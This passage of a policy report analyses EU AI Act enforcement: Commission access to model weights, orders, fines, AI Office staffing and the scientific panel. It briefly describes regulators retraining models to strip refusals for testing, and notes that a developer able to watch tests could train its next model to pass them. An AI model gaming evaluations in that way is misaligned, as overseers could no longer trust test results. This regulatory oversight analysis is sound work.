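Testers who use a finished product through its ordinary interface see only what its safeguards let through. With access to the weights, they can retrain the model to stop refusing requests and then measure what it can do. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds, so that a provider cannot meet the requirement with a connection too slow to use. It can make the provider switch off logging, since a company that could watch the tests might learn the questions and train its next model to pass them.

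Developers had some warning of this. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* that a draft covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The final text covers all three.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, through an open call, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but the requirement could shrink an already small pool, because many people who can test frontier models learned how by working for the companies that make them. A provider may object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert isn't independent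 or doesn't meet the other legal criteria.

The Commission must make each access request by formal decision, specifying the components, the technical means and the time limit, so the legal doubt about simple requests does not arise here. But someone at the AI Office has to know which components to name, because if the decision specifies the wrong kind of access, the Commission may get only that access.

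### Orders and commitments

If an investigation finds a problem, the Commission can move on to what the Act politely calls requesting measures. These are orders in practice, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

1. Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the training summary and the appointment of an EU representative.
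2. Measures to mitigate a risk, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU.
3. Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The list does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties that frontier-risk experts care about most. If a provider protected the weights of a highly capable model badly, it would breach Article 55 and the Commission could fine it. But to order better protection as a risk-mitigation measure, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and establish a serious concern. The text is narrower than the Future of Life Institute's summary, which describes the first kind of order as covering providers' obligations in general.

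The Commission's most drastic order, taking a model off the market, has the fewest conditions. Article 93 requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate", not that an evaluation come first. Read literally, Article 93 could make banning a model procedurally easier than ordering its repair. I expect a court would close that gap by invoking proportionality, the principle that an authority must not go further than its aim requires. The Commission would then have to explain why a milder order would not have worked.

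Withdrawal also works better for models offered only as an online service, because the company can quickly switch off access for European customers. A company that has published its model's weights can stop offering downloads, but it cannot retrieve the copies that people already have. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems but not for models, so the Commission will have to work out what a recall of published weights would require.

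A negotiated outcome is more likely than any of these orders. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to settling a competition case, in which a company promises to change its behaviour and the Commission does not formally find that it broke the law.

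Commitments could suit both sides. The provider avoids a finding of guilt, and the Commission gets a change within months instead of a judgment years later. The Commission can also deal with matters under Article 55 without proving that a company's testing fell short of the state of the art. But a company may offer promises too vague for anybody to check. Christoph expects providers to read vague early assurances as a sign that the AI Office does not want a confrontation.

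It should be clearer whether a provider can be fined for breaking a binding commitment. The European Commission can reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the case was closed on the basis of misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. But Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", and commitments are offered by the provider. Lawyers could dispute whether breaking one is itself grounds for a fine or only for reopening the case. The Commission could help by stating the required measures explicitly in its commitment decision.

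### Emergency measures

The implementing regulation adds a power with no counterpart in Articles 91 to 93. Before opening proceedings for a fine, the European Commission can order interim measures if a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act makes the matter urgent. These measures can include stopping a company from making a model available. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that on first examination the evidence points to a breach.

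The power to ban a product on preliminary evidence may be the Commission's most useful tool against a fast-moving danger, but it may also be the easiest to attack in court. An implementing regulation can set out how a law works but cannot add to it, and Article 101 requires the Commission to provide "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". A provider could argue that this power is neither of these.

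The Commission can reasonably reply that the regulation merely describes an existing power, because Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and EU product law already allows urgent action before a hearing. I think this argument is good enough for the Commission to use the power in a real emergency, but the first company to face such an order will almost certainly challenge that argument.

### The provider's rights and the length of a case

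Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to appeal. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency it may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

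Proceedings for a fine have fuller safeguards. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to submit written observations, up from 14 in the March draft. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see all the documents without redactions, on condition that they do not pass the contents to their client. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. Neither the provider nor these outside advisers have a right to the internal papers of the Commission or the scientific panel. Panel members can therefore discuss a company's model frankly among themselves,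 although the Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Any step in its investigation, such as an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to an overall limit of ten. If a breach ended on 1 October 2026, the Commission would normally have until 1 October 2031. A request for information on 1 October 2030 would move the deadline to October 2035, and later requests could extend it to October 2036 at the latest. Time during which a case about the decision is before the EU courts does not count. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

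These limits are long enough that an understaffed office can let a file wait without losing the case. They do little to speed up investigations, since the regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers took effect and two weeks before the first requests.

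### How large a fine can be

Article 101 sets one ceiling for every offence. If *T* is the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the maximum fine is

the higher of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies.

| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €15 million | 75% |
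| €100 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

The company in the last row is about the size of Alphabet, Google's parent company, for which Christoph puts the maximum fine at more than €9 billion. The first row could be a young company with one successful model. Its maximum fine is far higher relative to its revenue, because the ceiling never falls below €15 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is very unlikely to fine a start-up three quarters of its annual revenue.

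Christoph also describes a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that refuse information or access to a model. Article 101 has no such tier. Its single 3% ceiling covers four offences: breaching the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it badly, failing to comply with a measure, and failing to give access for an evaluation. The lower figure probably comes from the Act's general penalties, which apply to other companies. The compliance firm Sorena lists 1% or €7.5 million among those penalties, for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The general rules also give small firms the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 does not.

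The single ceiling is better for enforcement. A provider's internal tests might show that it ignored a serious risk. If hiding the tests could cost it at most 1% of turnover and the breach they reveal could cost 3%, the provider would have a financial reason to hide them. A single ceiling weakens that incentive, although hiding the tests may still save the provider money if the Commission cannot prove the breach by other means.

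It is less clear whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, but large groups often develop and sell a model through subsidiaries. In competition law the Commission can usually count the whole corporate group's turnover, and Christoph's figure for Alphabet assumes the same here. If a court counted only the turnover of the subsidiary that is legally the provider, the maximum fine could fall by billions.

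Basing the ceiling on the previous year's turnover also helps companies that are growing fast. A provider whose turnover triples from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year would face a maximum fine of €300 million, or 1% of its current turnover. Postponing an important release by a few months could easily cost such a company more than the fine.

Article 101 lists only fines among the penalties the Commission may impose. It mentions "periodic penalty payments", which accumulate until a company complies, when explaining how to set the amount. The implementing regulation also mentions these payments but does not create a power to order them. The Commission therefore seems to lack the standard tool for making an unwilling company give it access. If the company kept refusing, the Commission could perhaps fine it again, but that would require another proceeding.

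### How strong the powers are

The claim that these powers are exceptionally strong is most accurate for access to models. Few governments have the legal power to demand a frontier model's weights, test the model unobserved and work with an employee's access privileges. But Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials search a company's offices or compel its engineers to answer questions in person, so if a provider conceals an embarrassing test result, the Commission has to learn of it from someone else.

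The need to prove that a provider acted intentionally or negligently is a bigger obstacle for the Commission than the size of the fines. EU courts have not made such proof very hard in other fields. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, a 2023 data protection case, the Court of Justice held that it is enough if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it actually knew. A provider that ignores a deadline or never publishes its training summary would have little defence.

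Negligence is harder to prove where the duty is vague, as with state-of-the-art testing, because a company can produce its own respected experts to defend its methods. A company that signed the Code of Practice and then skipped a measure it had promised to take can hardly plead ignorance, while one that followed the Code closely has a good defence against a charge of negligence. Companies that refused to sign have neither this problem nor this protection, and the Commission will have to establish from scratch in each case what care they should have taken.

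The fine must reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider has made. The Commission will therefore probably fine cooperative companies well below the ceiling for a first offence, and any estimate of deterrence that assumes a fine of the full 3% is too optimistic.

The Court of Justice can also review every Commission decision under the Act, according to the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. It has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Judges usually give the Commission some leeway on complex technical questions, but they check that its evidence is accurate and complete and that it supports the conclusion. A company with billions at stake will hire the best technical witnesses it can find. The AI Office needs experts who can answer them, and it needs those experts' work on file before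 the decision, since lawyers cannot easily repair a weak evaluation afterwards.

The rules apply to foreign companies that place a model on the EU market, even if they have no physical presence in Europe. The Future of Life Institute notes that a provider also does this when it sells its own product containing the model in the EU. The institute thinks the rules might also apply to a developer that sells its model only outside the EU, if another firm builds the model into a product for Europe, but no authority has confirmed this.

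Member states' authorities can enforce a Commission fine against assets in the EU, but a court in California or Hangzhou has no general duty to help collect it. This hardly matters for Google or Microsoft, which have large European businesses. A developer that offers its model as a free download and earns nothing in Europe has much less to lose. The Commission could order it to restrict the model, but might have to rely on European hosting sites and customers to make the order effective.

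The Commission's powers are narrower for another few months because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to document which of their models qualify for the later deadline. Some companies will probably argue that a product updated in 2026 is still the model they released in early 2025, since the Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life. That argument would fail for a model trained from scratch, but officials would need the training records to tell the difference.

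The Commission may be unable to punish a breach that ended in the year before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to impose fines. A breach that continued after that date is easier to pursue, and a company that still has not filed a required report arguably commits a new breach each day.

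## Staff, skills and budget of the AI Office

About half of the AI Office's staff enforce the AI Act. The others fund research, promote the use of AI and coordinate policy. Published headcounts differ mostly because some cover the whole office and others only the people who supervise models.

### Reconciling the headcounts

The most reliable total comes from Virkkunen's spring 2026 answer to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos, Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. The later figures came from journalists. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave one for the unit that evaluates models. Politis published a count of both enforcement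 units, Uuk relayed one from the New York Times, and the news site Forkast gave a figure for the whole office.

| Date in 2026 | People | Who the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | More than 140 | Whole AI Office | Pisonero Hernández |
| Spring | More than 40 | AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July | 36 | AI safety unit | Stan |
| Early August | 71 | AI safety unit plus regulation and compliance unit | Politis |
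| Around August | Roughly 165 | Whole AI Office | Forkast |
| September | About 40 | AI safety unit | Uuk |

The figures of 36 and 40 are for the same unit. A few people may have left between spring and July, or one count may include trainees and officials on loan from national governments. If 36 is right for July, the regulation and compliance unit had about 35 people.

The total of 165 is the least reliable figure. The European Commission long listed "more than 125 staff" on its website, and it plans to fill about 40 posts in 2027. These add up to 165, so the total may combine an old count with people not yet hired. A safer estimate for late 2026 is somewhat more than 140 people, of whom 70 to 75 enforce the Act.

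The office has grown more slowly than the Commission intended. Kroet reported that officials told member states in early 2024 that it would need about 100 people, 80 of them from outside the Commission. The plan soon rose to more than 140, according to EUbusiness. But in December of that year Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted only about 85 staff, about 30 of them working specifically on the AI Act. By the autumn of 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and wanted 35 more before the new year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Virkkunen's answer a few months later suggests that the Commission missed the resulting target of 160 by up to 20 people.

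The AI Office is small for its job, but if Voss was counting roughly the same teams, the number of people enforcing the Act more than doubled in 20 months.

### What the staff can do

The AI Office has six units, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Four work on robotics, health, AI "for societal good" and innovation policy. Their staff support research, help companies adopt AI and organise projects in areas such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. The other two units are responsible for enforcement. Unit A.2 (regulation and compliance) handles the law and its procedures. Unit A.3 (AI safety) examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

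Virkkunen told Müller that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise suits the incidents of 2026, which were mostly break-ins by AI agents. It is less useful for judging whether a model meaningfully helps someone grow a pathogen, which requires a biologist who also understands language models.

Some of the early recruits came from the frontier-risk field. Transformer reports that the safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and that Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. These appointments are a small example of experts moving into the bureaucracy, as Haas described. People with this background now help decide what the Commission asks developers, and that may matter more than writing another advisory report.

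The Commission wants more of them. In July it invited applications for about 40 posts in the two enforcement units, to be filled during 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes four kinds of job:

- technology specialists, who would build and run model evaluations and investigate possible breaches;
- legal officers, with at least two or three years of relevant experience, including hands-on work on compliance or investigations;
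- operations specialists, who would keep track of each provider's correspondence and notice missed deadlines;
- paralegals, who would manage evidence and case files.

The specialisms on the technical list include interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), alignment, jailbreaking, the security of model weights and loss of control. The list also includes social scientists and experts on fundamental rights. The Commission does not say how many of the 40 posts each profile will get, so it is unclear whether it is mainly hiring people to test models or to run cases.

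The AI Office needs staff to track deadlines and notice when a company has not sent in an incident report. In a dispute over whether a developer tested its model properly, it would also need engineers who can find the flaw in the tests and lawyers who can explain it to a judge.

The AI Office's scarcest expertise may be in AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the office as probably understaffed and this gap as acute. The paper points to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and focuses almost entirely on the risks of agents. METR has 30 employees, nearly as many as the AI Office's safety unit, whose staff must also cover biological weapons, manipulation and everything else in the Code of Practice's safety chapter. The comparison is slightly unfair because METR designs new tests, which a regulator can often borrow, but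 the AI Office also has to read compliance reports, which METR does not.

### Contracts, pay and slow hiring

All the new posts are for contract agents, a category of temporary EU staff. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a maximum of six years. The notice for a legal officer in unit A.2 (European Commission, 2026) also includes a nine-month probation period, so an employee who passes has three months left on the first contract.

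The six-year limit is awkward because the Commission can have ten years or more to fine a company. An investigator who joins in January 2027 would have to leave this kind of contract by January 2033, possibly before the judgment in a case they opened. The company may well keep the same lawyers throughout. Permanent officials provide some continuity, and contract staff can move into permanent jobs, but a regulator that relies mostly on temporary employees for technical knowledge will keep losing it.

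Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory command of another. They must also register in the Commission's recruitment database, pass a computer-based test, and complete an interview and a medical check. In 2025 the process took several months, and Risto Uuk told Transformer that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

The citizenship rule may limit the AI Office's hiring more than the paperwork does. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank interface, said that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many of those people move to the United States or to hubs such as London and Paris. Many of the people who have tested frontier models are British or American, so they are ineligible for these jobs at any salary.

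Transformer also blames pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. According to the official notices, the Commission encourages applicants from 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany and Poland, but reserves no posts for any nationality and promises to recruit on merit. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal quota existed and thought an implicit political wish for diversity was more likely.

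Pay is the best-known obstacle to hiring. The jobs the AI Office advertised in 2025 paid between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax. Technical employees at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but that for AI experts "they don't compete". Baneth said the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more.

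Even doubling the salaries would therefore not close the gap, so the AI Office has to recruit people who want the job for reasons other than pay. Möller's move from Google shows that such people exist. An engineer who believes that frontier models are dangerous may be attracted by the power to demand a model's weights. But such people can also work elsewhere, and at least two members of the AI Office left for the UK institute in 2025.

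By July 2026 the European Commission (2026) was advertising for an administrative assistant in unit A.2 of the AI Office, whose main tasks might include helping to recruit lawyers, technologists and other staff for the office's new duties.

### The Lead Scientific Adviser

The two most important technical posts stayed empty the longest. When the AI Office opened in mid-2024, the Commission had chosen heads for the office and most of its units, but not a head of AI safety or a chief scientist, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The Commission expected to announce both that summer.

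The safety unit did not get a head until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse was appointed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reports that he has two decades of experience in digital policy. That experience is useful for steering files through the Commission, but his policy background made the scientific post more important.

The Lead Scientific Adviser guides the office's scientific work on GPAI models, especially their testing and evaluation, and works closely with the safety unit, according to the job advertisement reported by Kroet. Applications closed in December 2024. While the post was vacant, Petropoulos and Reddel warned the Commission in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* not to give the job to one of its own officials. They argued that the adviser would influence whom the office hired,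 and that good scientists would be reluctant to join unless a respected scientist was in charge. They wanted the Commission to approach world-class researchers directly.

In the summer of 2026, more than a year and a half after applications closed, the Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford, as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor. He will support the office's assessment of GPAI models and its work on testing and innovation, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Abate's field is verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system will behave as its designers intend. Researchers can so far prove very little of this kind about large language models, but the habit of asking exactly what a piece of evidence establishes should be valuable in a regulator.

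The Commission thus picked the sort of person that Petropoulos and Reddel had asked for, though outsiders cannot tell whether their article influenced the choice. The delay probably mattered, because by the time Abate arrived, the office had already recruited most of its safety staff, negotiated the Code of Practice and settled the rules for access to models. The Commission also lists him among the 60 members of the scientific panel, so if he keeps both roles, he will advise the office from both inside and outside.

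### Money

The best available figure for the starting budget of the entire AI Office is €46.5 million, which Transformer takes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In early 2024 the Commission told member states that it had not counted on any additional money for the office in the EU's 2021–2027 budget. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the Commission would redistribute existing funds and whether the office would have enough staff.

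Part of the money for evaluation goes to contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to provide technical help with AI safety. It divided the work by type of risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Contractors were to model the risks, develop tests and help run them. Spread over several years and risks, €9 million is enough to test a few models competently but not to test all of them continuously.

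No public breakdown shows how much the two enforcement units spend each year or how much computing power is available to them. The computing power they need depends on the kind of test. Officials can require a provider to let them work on its own infrastructure, so they don't have to host a huge model themselves. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes far more computing power, and the Commission would have to pay for it or persuade someone else to do so.

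The planned posts would cost little compared with the fines the Act allows. Assuming a round figure of €100,000 a year for each contract agent, 40 of them would cost the Commission €4 million a year, just over 1% of the maximum fine for a single company with a turnover of €10 billion. But the AI Office doesn't keep the fines it collects, and the Act contains no annual levy on model providers to pay for their supervision.

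Even this modest expansion is uncertain, because the Commission made all 40 posts conditional on the 2027 budget and on the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, and reserved the right to "adjust, postpone or cease recruitment". This seriously weakens the argument that a statute locks in what the experts won. A government that dislikes a provider's duties would need a public amendment of the Act to repeal them, but it can achieve part of the same result, with little notice outside Brussels, by holding down an administrative budget.

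### The tasks that the AI Omnibus added

The new staff will also have new work, because the AI Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to finished AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model and to those inside very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the systems that EU institutions use.

ChatGPT belongs to both groups, because OpenAI builds it on its own models and the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine. Before the Omnibus, the AI Office was responsible for the models inside ChatGPT and national authorities for much of the rest. Having a single authority for both is simpler, because officials who have already studied a model's documentation don't have to start again when there is a problem with the product built on it. OpenAI also cannot tell one regulator that the fault is in the part another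 regulator supervises.

Yet these duties bring in a different kind of case, because the AI Office must now check whether chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine, whether companies label AI-generated images, and whether products break the Act's bans. From December 2027 it will also have to apply the high-risk rules to the systems it supervises. A company with three frontier models may sell dozens of products based on them, and many more people will complain about products than about the security of model weights.

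According to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, the Commission planned to hire 53 more staff when it proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. They were to centralise enforcement and manage a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new systems under supervision. The 2026 call is for about 40, and the Commission has not promised how many of those will work on frontier models. If the new tasks do need 53 people, they might occupy all the new recruits, leaving supervision of frontier models no better staffed than before.

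Rights groups have long complained that frontier risk takes attention away from present harms. Inside the AI Office, the opposite may soon happen, because a complaint about a chatbot that harms children is urgent, easy to understand and often provable, whereas staff can always deal with a doubtful biosecurity evaluation later.

The procedure for these cases wasn't ready when the powers over models took effect. The Commission has since drafted an implementing regulation, and the Future of Life Institute commented on it in November in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. The AI Office could also share some of the work with the Commission's Digital Services Act team. Uuk summarises a study of ChatGPT by Lena-Maria Böswald, who recommends that the two link their risk assessments, since a provider's documents under one law can inform a case under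 the other.

### A workload example

A rough calculation shows how thinly the safety unit could be spread. It uses the figure of 40 staff and four assumptions, none of which comes from the Commission:

- 12 providers have models with systemic risk.
- They have 30 such models between them.
- A quarter of the unit's time goes to management, recruitment, guidance and meetings.
- One contested investigation occupies ten people full time.

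| Staff available for routine supervision | Number | Per provider | Per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole unit | 40 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| After management and other duties | 30 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| During one contested investigation | 20 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| During two contested investigations | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With one investigation under way, the AI Office has two thirds of a full-time employee for each model. At 220 working days a year, that is about 147 days per model, or 37 days for each of the four systemic risks that the Commission emphasises. In 37 days, a good specialist can read a safety report closely, question the company and repeat a few tests. Designing an independent evaluation, running it and checking the results would take longer, and the company might have released a new model by then.

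The row with two investigations is plausible, given reports in early December that cases against both OpenAI and Anthropic might open within weeks. Ten people would not be a large team for a case against a company that can hire several law firms and assign its own engineers to the defence.

The example makes the office look weaker than it is in two ways. It leaves out the lawyers in unit A.2, who would do much of the work in any contested case, and it treats every model as equally demanding, although a provider's models usually share a safety framework and much of their documentation. However, the assumption of 30 models may soon be too low, since training runs keep growing while the legal threshold stays the same.

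### How many people would be enough

The most prominent estimate of the staff needed comes from Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030. Christoph reports that the group judged both the AI Office's staffing and its projected budget inadequate. Voss had already called in December 2024 for at least 200 people in units A.2 and A.3 alone. An article in the European Business Review pointed to Virkkunen's promise of 200 staff to enforce the Digital Services Act.

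Voss's target of 200 would include people working on high-risk systems and banned practices, while Pour Demain's 160 would all supervise GPAI models. If the Commission fills every planned post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. They would then need another 49 to reach 160 by 2030, or only about 16 a year. But some of the 111 will be working on chatbots and other products, so the actual gap to Pour Demain's target will be larger than 49.

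Any such target depends heavily on what one assumes about the workload. A simple formula makes this visible:

staff needed = (*m* × *p* + *c* × *t*) ÷ (1 − *o*)

Here *m* is the number of models, *p* the number of people supervising each model, *c* the number of contested cases at any time, *t* the number of people on each case, and *o* the share of time spent on other duties. With 40 models, two people per model, four cases, ten people per case and a quarter of the time spent on other duties, the result is (80 + 40) ÷ 0.75, or 160 people. These inputs were chosen to reproduce Pour Demain's total and are not the group's own. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

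| Change | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| One person per model | 107 |
| One contested case | 120 |
| Eight contested cases | 213 |
| 15 models | 93 |
| 80 models | 267 |

So a team of 160 is a reasonable planning figure, but the estimate is too rough to distinguish it from 150 or 170. The number of models matters most in this example, and the Commission partly controls it. If the Commission raised the threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 operations to a level that only the most capable models reach, a team of about 100 might do work that would otherwise need well over 200. But a smaller, dangerous model could then go unnoticed until somebody pointed it out. The worst combination is to delay the decision on the threshold and also hire slowly, because the number of models would then grow faster than the team.

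Under almost any of these assumptions, though, about 40 safety staff are too few to do more than review paperwork and pursue one or two serious cases. Critics of the AI Office's capacity are right about that even if the figure of 160 is inexact.

### Whether outsiders can fill the gap

Defenders of the current arrangement reply that the AI Office doesn't have to employ everyone it relies on. Competition authorities hire economists for individual cases, and medicines regulators depend heavily on tests that companies pay for. The AI Office could use private evaluators, members of the scientific panel and other public bodies, and keep its own staff for decisions that only officials can take.

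In July 2026 the AI Office held an online workshop on what should count as a qualified and independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that 19 of the 20 selected organisations took part. The office presented a system for scoring evaluators on their skills and on their freedom from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants were broadly positive, but they raised questions and concerns, and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence.

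A good scoring system would save the AI Office a lot of work, because the office could accept the results of evaluators it trusts or repeat only a sample of their tests. If a low score loses evaluators business, the system would also give them a reason to turn down contracts that compromise them.

But there are few qualified evaluators. The 20 organisations were chosen for a workshop, so a few more surely exist. Their skills also differ, and a firm that is excellent at finding security holes may know nothing about biological viruses. Providers need outside evaluators too, for the assessments that the Code of Practice expects of them, and every contract an evaluator signs with a developer gives the Commission a reason to question that evaluator's independence.

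Suppose the Commission can choose from 20 experts, and 12 of them have worked for a provider in the past year. That leaves eight without a recent financial tie. If only three of the eight can assess biological risks, and two of those three are busy, the Commission has one candidate, to whom the provider may object. These numbers are invented, but the conflict between independence and expertise is real. Excluding everyone who has worked with a frontier developer could leave the office with independent evaluators who have no inside experience of frontier models.

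Members of the scientific panel can help more with difficult judgements than with labour. If each of the 60 members gave ten days a year, a figure assumed for illustration, they would contribute 600 days, or the work of fewer than three full-time staff. That would not be enough to run evaluations, but it could be very valuable if members spent the time deciding which evaluation to run or finding the weak point in a provider's argument.

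The AI Office can also get help from other public bodies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department to which the Office belongs, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to Mythos. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Christoph describes an international network that is developing common methods for evaluating models and whose members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Shared methods are probably the most useful of these contributions, because a test validated by one institute saves the others months of work.

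However, these bodies have their own governments and priorities, and ENISA's expertise covers only one of the risks. Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical staff than the AI Office, but it is outside the EU and has no duty to help with a case in Brussels. A company can also withdraw access it has offered voluntarily more easily than access the Commission has ordered.

Outside experts can add to a competent core team but cannot replace it, because using them also takes up staff time. An official has to write the contract, specify which parts of the model the evaluator may see, check for conflicts of interest and understand the results well enough to spot a mistake. If the findings are bad for the provider, officials must build a legal case on them and defend the method in court, perhaps years later. An office with 40 safety specialists can manage several such projects at a time,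 but one with five could not, however many evaluators were available.

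## The scientific panel and its power to issue qualified alerts

Only the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, the Act's formal warning about a particular model. An alert needs the support of 31 of the panel's 60 members. The AI Office doesn't have to act on an alert, but it must decide within two weeks whether to do so.

### How the panel works

Besides issuing alerts, the scientific panel's members advise the AI Office on evaluation and classification, and support national authorities that ask for help, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* sets out.

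Most of the panel's working rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). It caps the panel at 60 members, who serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. At least four fifths of the members (48 of the current 60) must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those 30 countries gets one to three seats, provided that someone qualified applies and the panel still covers the necessary fields. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

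Nationality therefore strongly affects who gets a seat, since half the panel is made up of one member from each of 30 countries. France's fourth-best applicant cannot get a seat, however good. But the rules also let the AI Office consult people it cannot employ, because up to 12 panel members can come from outside Europe's single market, while the Office's contract staff must be EU citizens.

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's secretariat. For each task, the Commission may, after consulting the chair, appoint two contributors and a rapporteur to lead the work. The Commission pays them only if the AI Office requested the task. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative can claim travel expenses at most. This is an odd incentive, because the most important alerts will probably be ones the AI Office did not request.

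| Step | Members who must support it | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing with outsiders | 3 | The chair, who may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Ask for a provider's information | 20 | The Commission |
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 | The panel issues it, and the AI Office decides what follows |
| Recommend a chair and vice-chair | 31 | The Commission |
| Adopt rules of procedure | 31 | The panel and the secretariat jointly |

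### Who the members are

The Commission took applications for the panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026, two months before the enforcement powers began.

The European Commission's list of panel members includes at least one national from each of the 27 member states, one each from Iceland and Norway, and none from Liechtenstein. The other 11 members include two each from Britain, Canada and the United States. Most members work at universities, and the rest come from civil society, independent research or organisations linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

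The call for applications required a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These include testing what models can do, cyber offence, protecting a model's weights from theft, and measuring the computation used in training. The panel's members have fairly mixed backgrounds. Yoshua Bengio is one of the founders of modern machine learning, Michèle Finck is a law professor, Jakub Growiec is an economist and Emilija Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's digital minister.

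Some institutions have several people on the panel. According to the University of Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two other members work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two more used to work there. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced the selection of another three. The five people with links to the Leverhulme Centre probably share some assumptions about which risks deserve attention, though they are too few to control a vote of 60.

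### How independent they are

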